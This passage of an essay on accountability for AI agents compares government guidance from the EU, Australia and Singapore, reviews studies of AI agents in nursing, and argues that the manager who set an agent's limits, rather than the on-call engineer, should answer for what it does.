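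Other governments concentrate on assigning accountability. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum statements*, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June, tell government agencies that a human should be accountable for an agent's decisions, even those it makes by itself over several steps. Singapore introduced a framework for companies in January (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to JD Supra's summary, *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026), the framework calls for clearly allocated responsibilities and approval checkpoints.

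None of the four documents in the table has a separate rule for incidents that nobody foresaw:

| Document | Status | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Overseers can detect the AI's unexpected performance |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on agents | Guidance | Agents stop and escalate when uncertain |
| CISA and Australian Signals Directorate, on industrial control | Voluntary guidance | Thresholds for returning to control without AI |
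| Australian Government, on agents | Standard for government agencies | People can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions |

The EU's provision concerns unexpected behavior by the AI. But an agent can behave as its makers expected and still apply the wrong fix when the system it is repairing fails in an unexpected way.

### What studies of nursing have not measured

There is very little evidence about which of these arrangements works. El Arab and colleagues searched five databases up to September 2026 for journal articles on AI agents and related systems in nursing, and found 28 reports. Thirteen clearly described a system that worked through several steps, adapted to what it found, and could use tools, act on its surroundings or hand work over as needed. Only two of those 13 tested nurses and AI working together with real patients.

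In one of the two studies, outpatients talked mainly to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the system detected that it was uncertain. These patients were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses. But the system failed to flag 6 of 40 responses that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. It would be hard to blame a nurse for those six, since the system didn't alert anyone to them. In the other study, an AI system made 1,606 calls to patients before medical procedures, and a registered nurse had to review and sign off on every one.

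None of the 28 reports compared ways of assigning accountability, or evaluated what happened after an AI error, such as who investigated it and how the patient got redress. El Arab and colleagues raise the concern that nurses may remain answerable for outputs they can't control, but say no study has demonstrated this. Their search covered only journal articles in English, so it would have missed hospitals' internal investigations.

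No such study of on-call engineers seems to exist either. A large company could run one by randomly choosing, for each team, whether the engineer who approves a fix or the manager who set the agent's limits answers for it. After six months of real incidents and drills, the company could compare how many wrong fixes engineers caught under each arrangement, how soon it told affected customers, and how openly people reported their own mistakes.

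### Whether an agent should have authority over new incidents

Organisations already answer for automated decisions. AWS's load balancers remove faulty servers from service without human approval, and AWS has to explain the result. A company could likewise let an agent act in some new incidents and answer for the outcome.

Under the cost rule, this makes most sense when waiting is expensive and the action is easy to reverse. For example, a company could let an agent that can't identify a failure send traffic to spare servers or pause a release for 15 minutes, then require a person to take over. The company would lose little by doing without an approver who catches one wrong fix in ten. It can also pay for refunds, which an engineer usually can't.

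An organisation can investigate or apologise only through particular people. If nobody is assigned to follow up, everyone may assume that somebody else is doing it. A company may also find it cheaper to keep paying refunds than to fix the cause. In a hospital or a vehicle, no payment makes up for the worst outcomes.

Naming one person as the owner avoids some of this. That person can choose between goals that nobody ranked in advance, and managers know whom to ask afterward. Someone who will have to explain the outcome also has a strong reason to demand better evidence and a working stop button before agreeing to go on call. The main objection, from Elish, is that a company that names a person but gives them no real control has mostly arranged for someone to take the blame.

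The two positions are easier to reconcile if the named person can be someone other than whoever answered the phone. The manager who gave the agent its authority had weeks to consider the limits, could have asked for tests, and can change the rule afterwards, so they are much better placed than the 3 a.m. engineer to answer for what the agent does within those limits. The engineer should answer for their own decisions once they have accepted the incident with enough evidence to judge it. At the shop, the manager would explain why the agent's report left out the risk to half-finished payments, the engineer would explain what they had checked, and the company would pay the refunds.

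The engineer would have to accept the incident explicitly. Until then, the agent would be limited to actions that are easy to reverse. An engineer who can't judge the case would decline it and call the next person, and the log would record who had authority at each point. Some engineers would still accept such cases under pressure, so managers would have to treat declining as a normal part of the job.

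Professions with personal duties are less free to divide answerability this way. El Arab and colleagues cite the International Council of Nurses, which holds nurses personally accountable for ethical practice. A hospital can't remove that duty, so it shouldn't ask a nurse to sign off on an agent's work if it can't give the nurse the time and information to check it.
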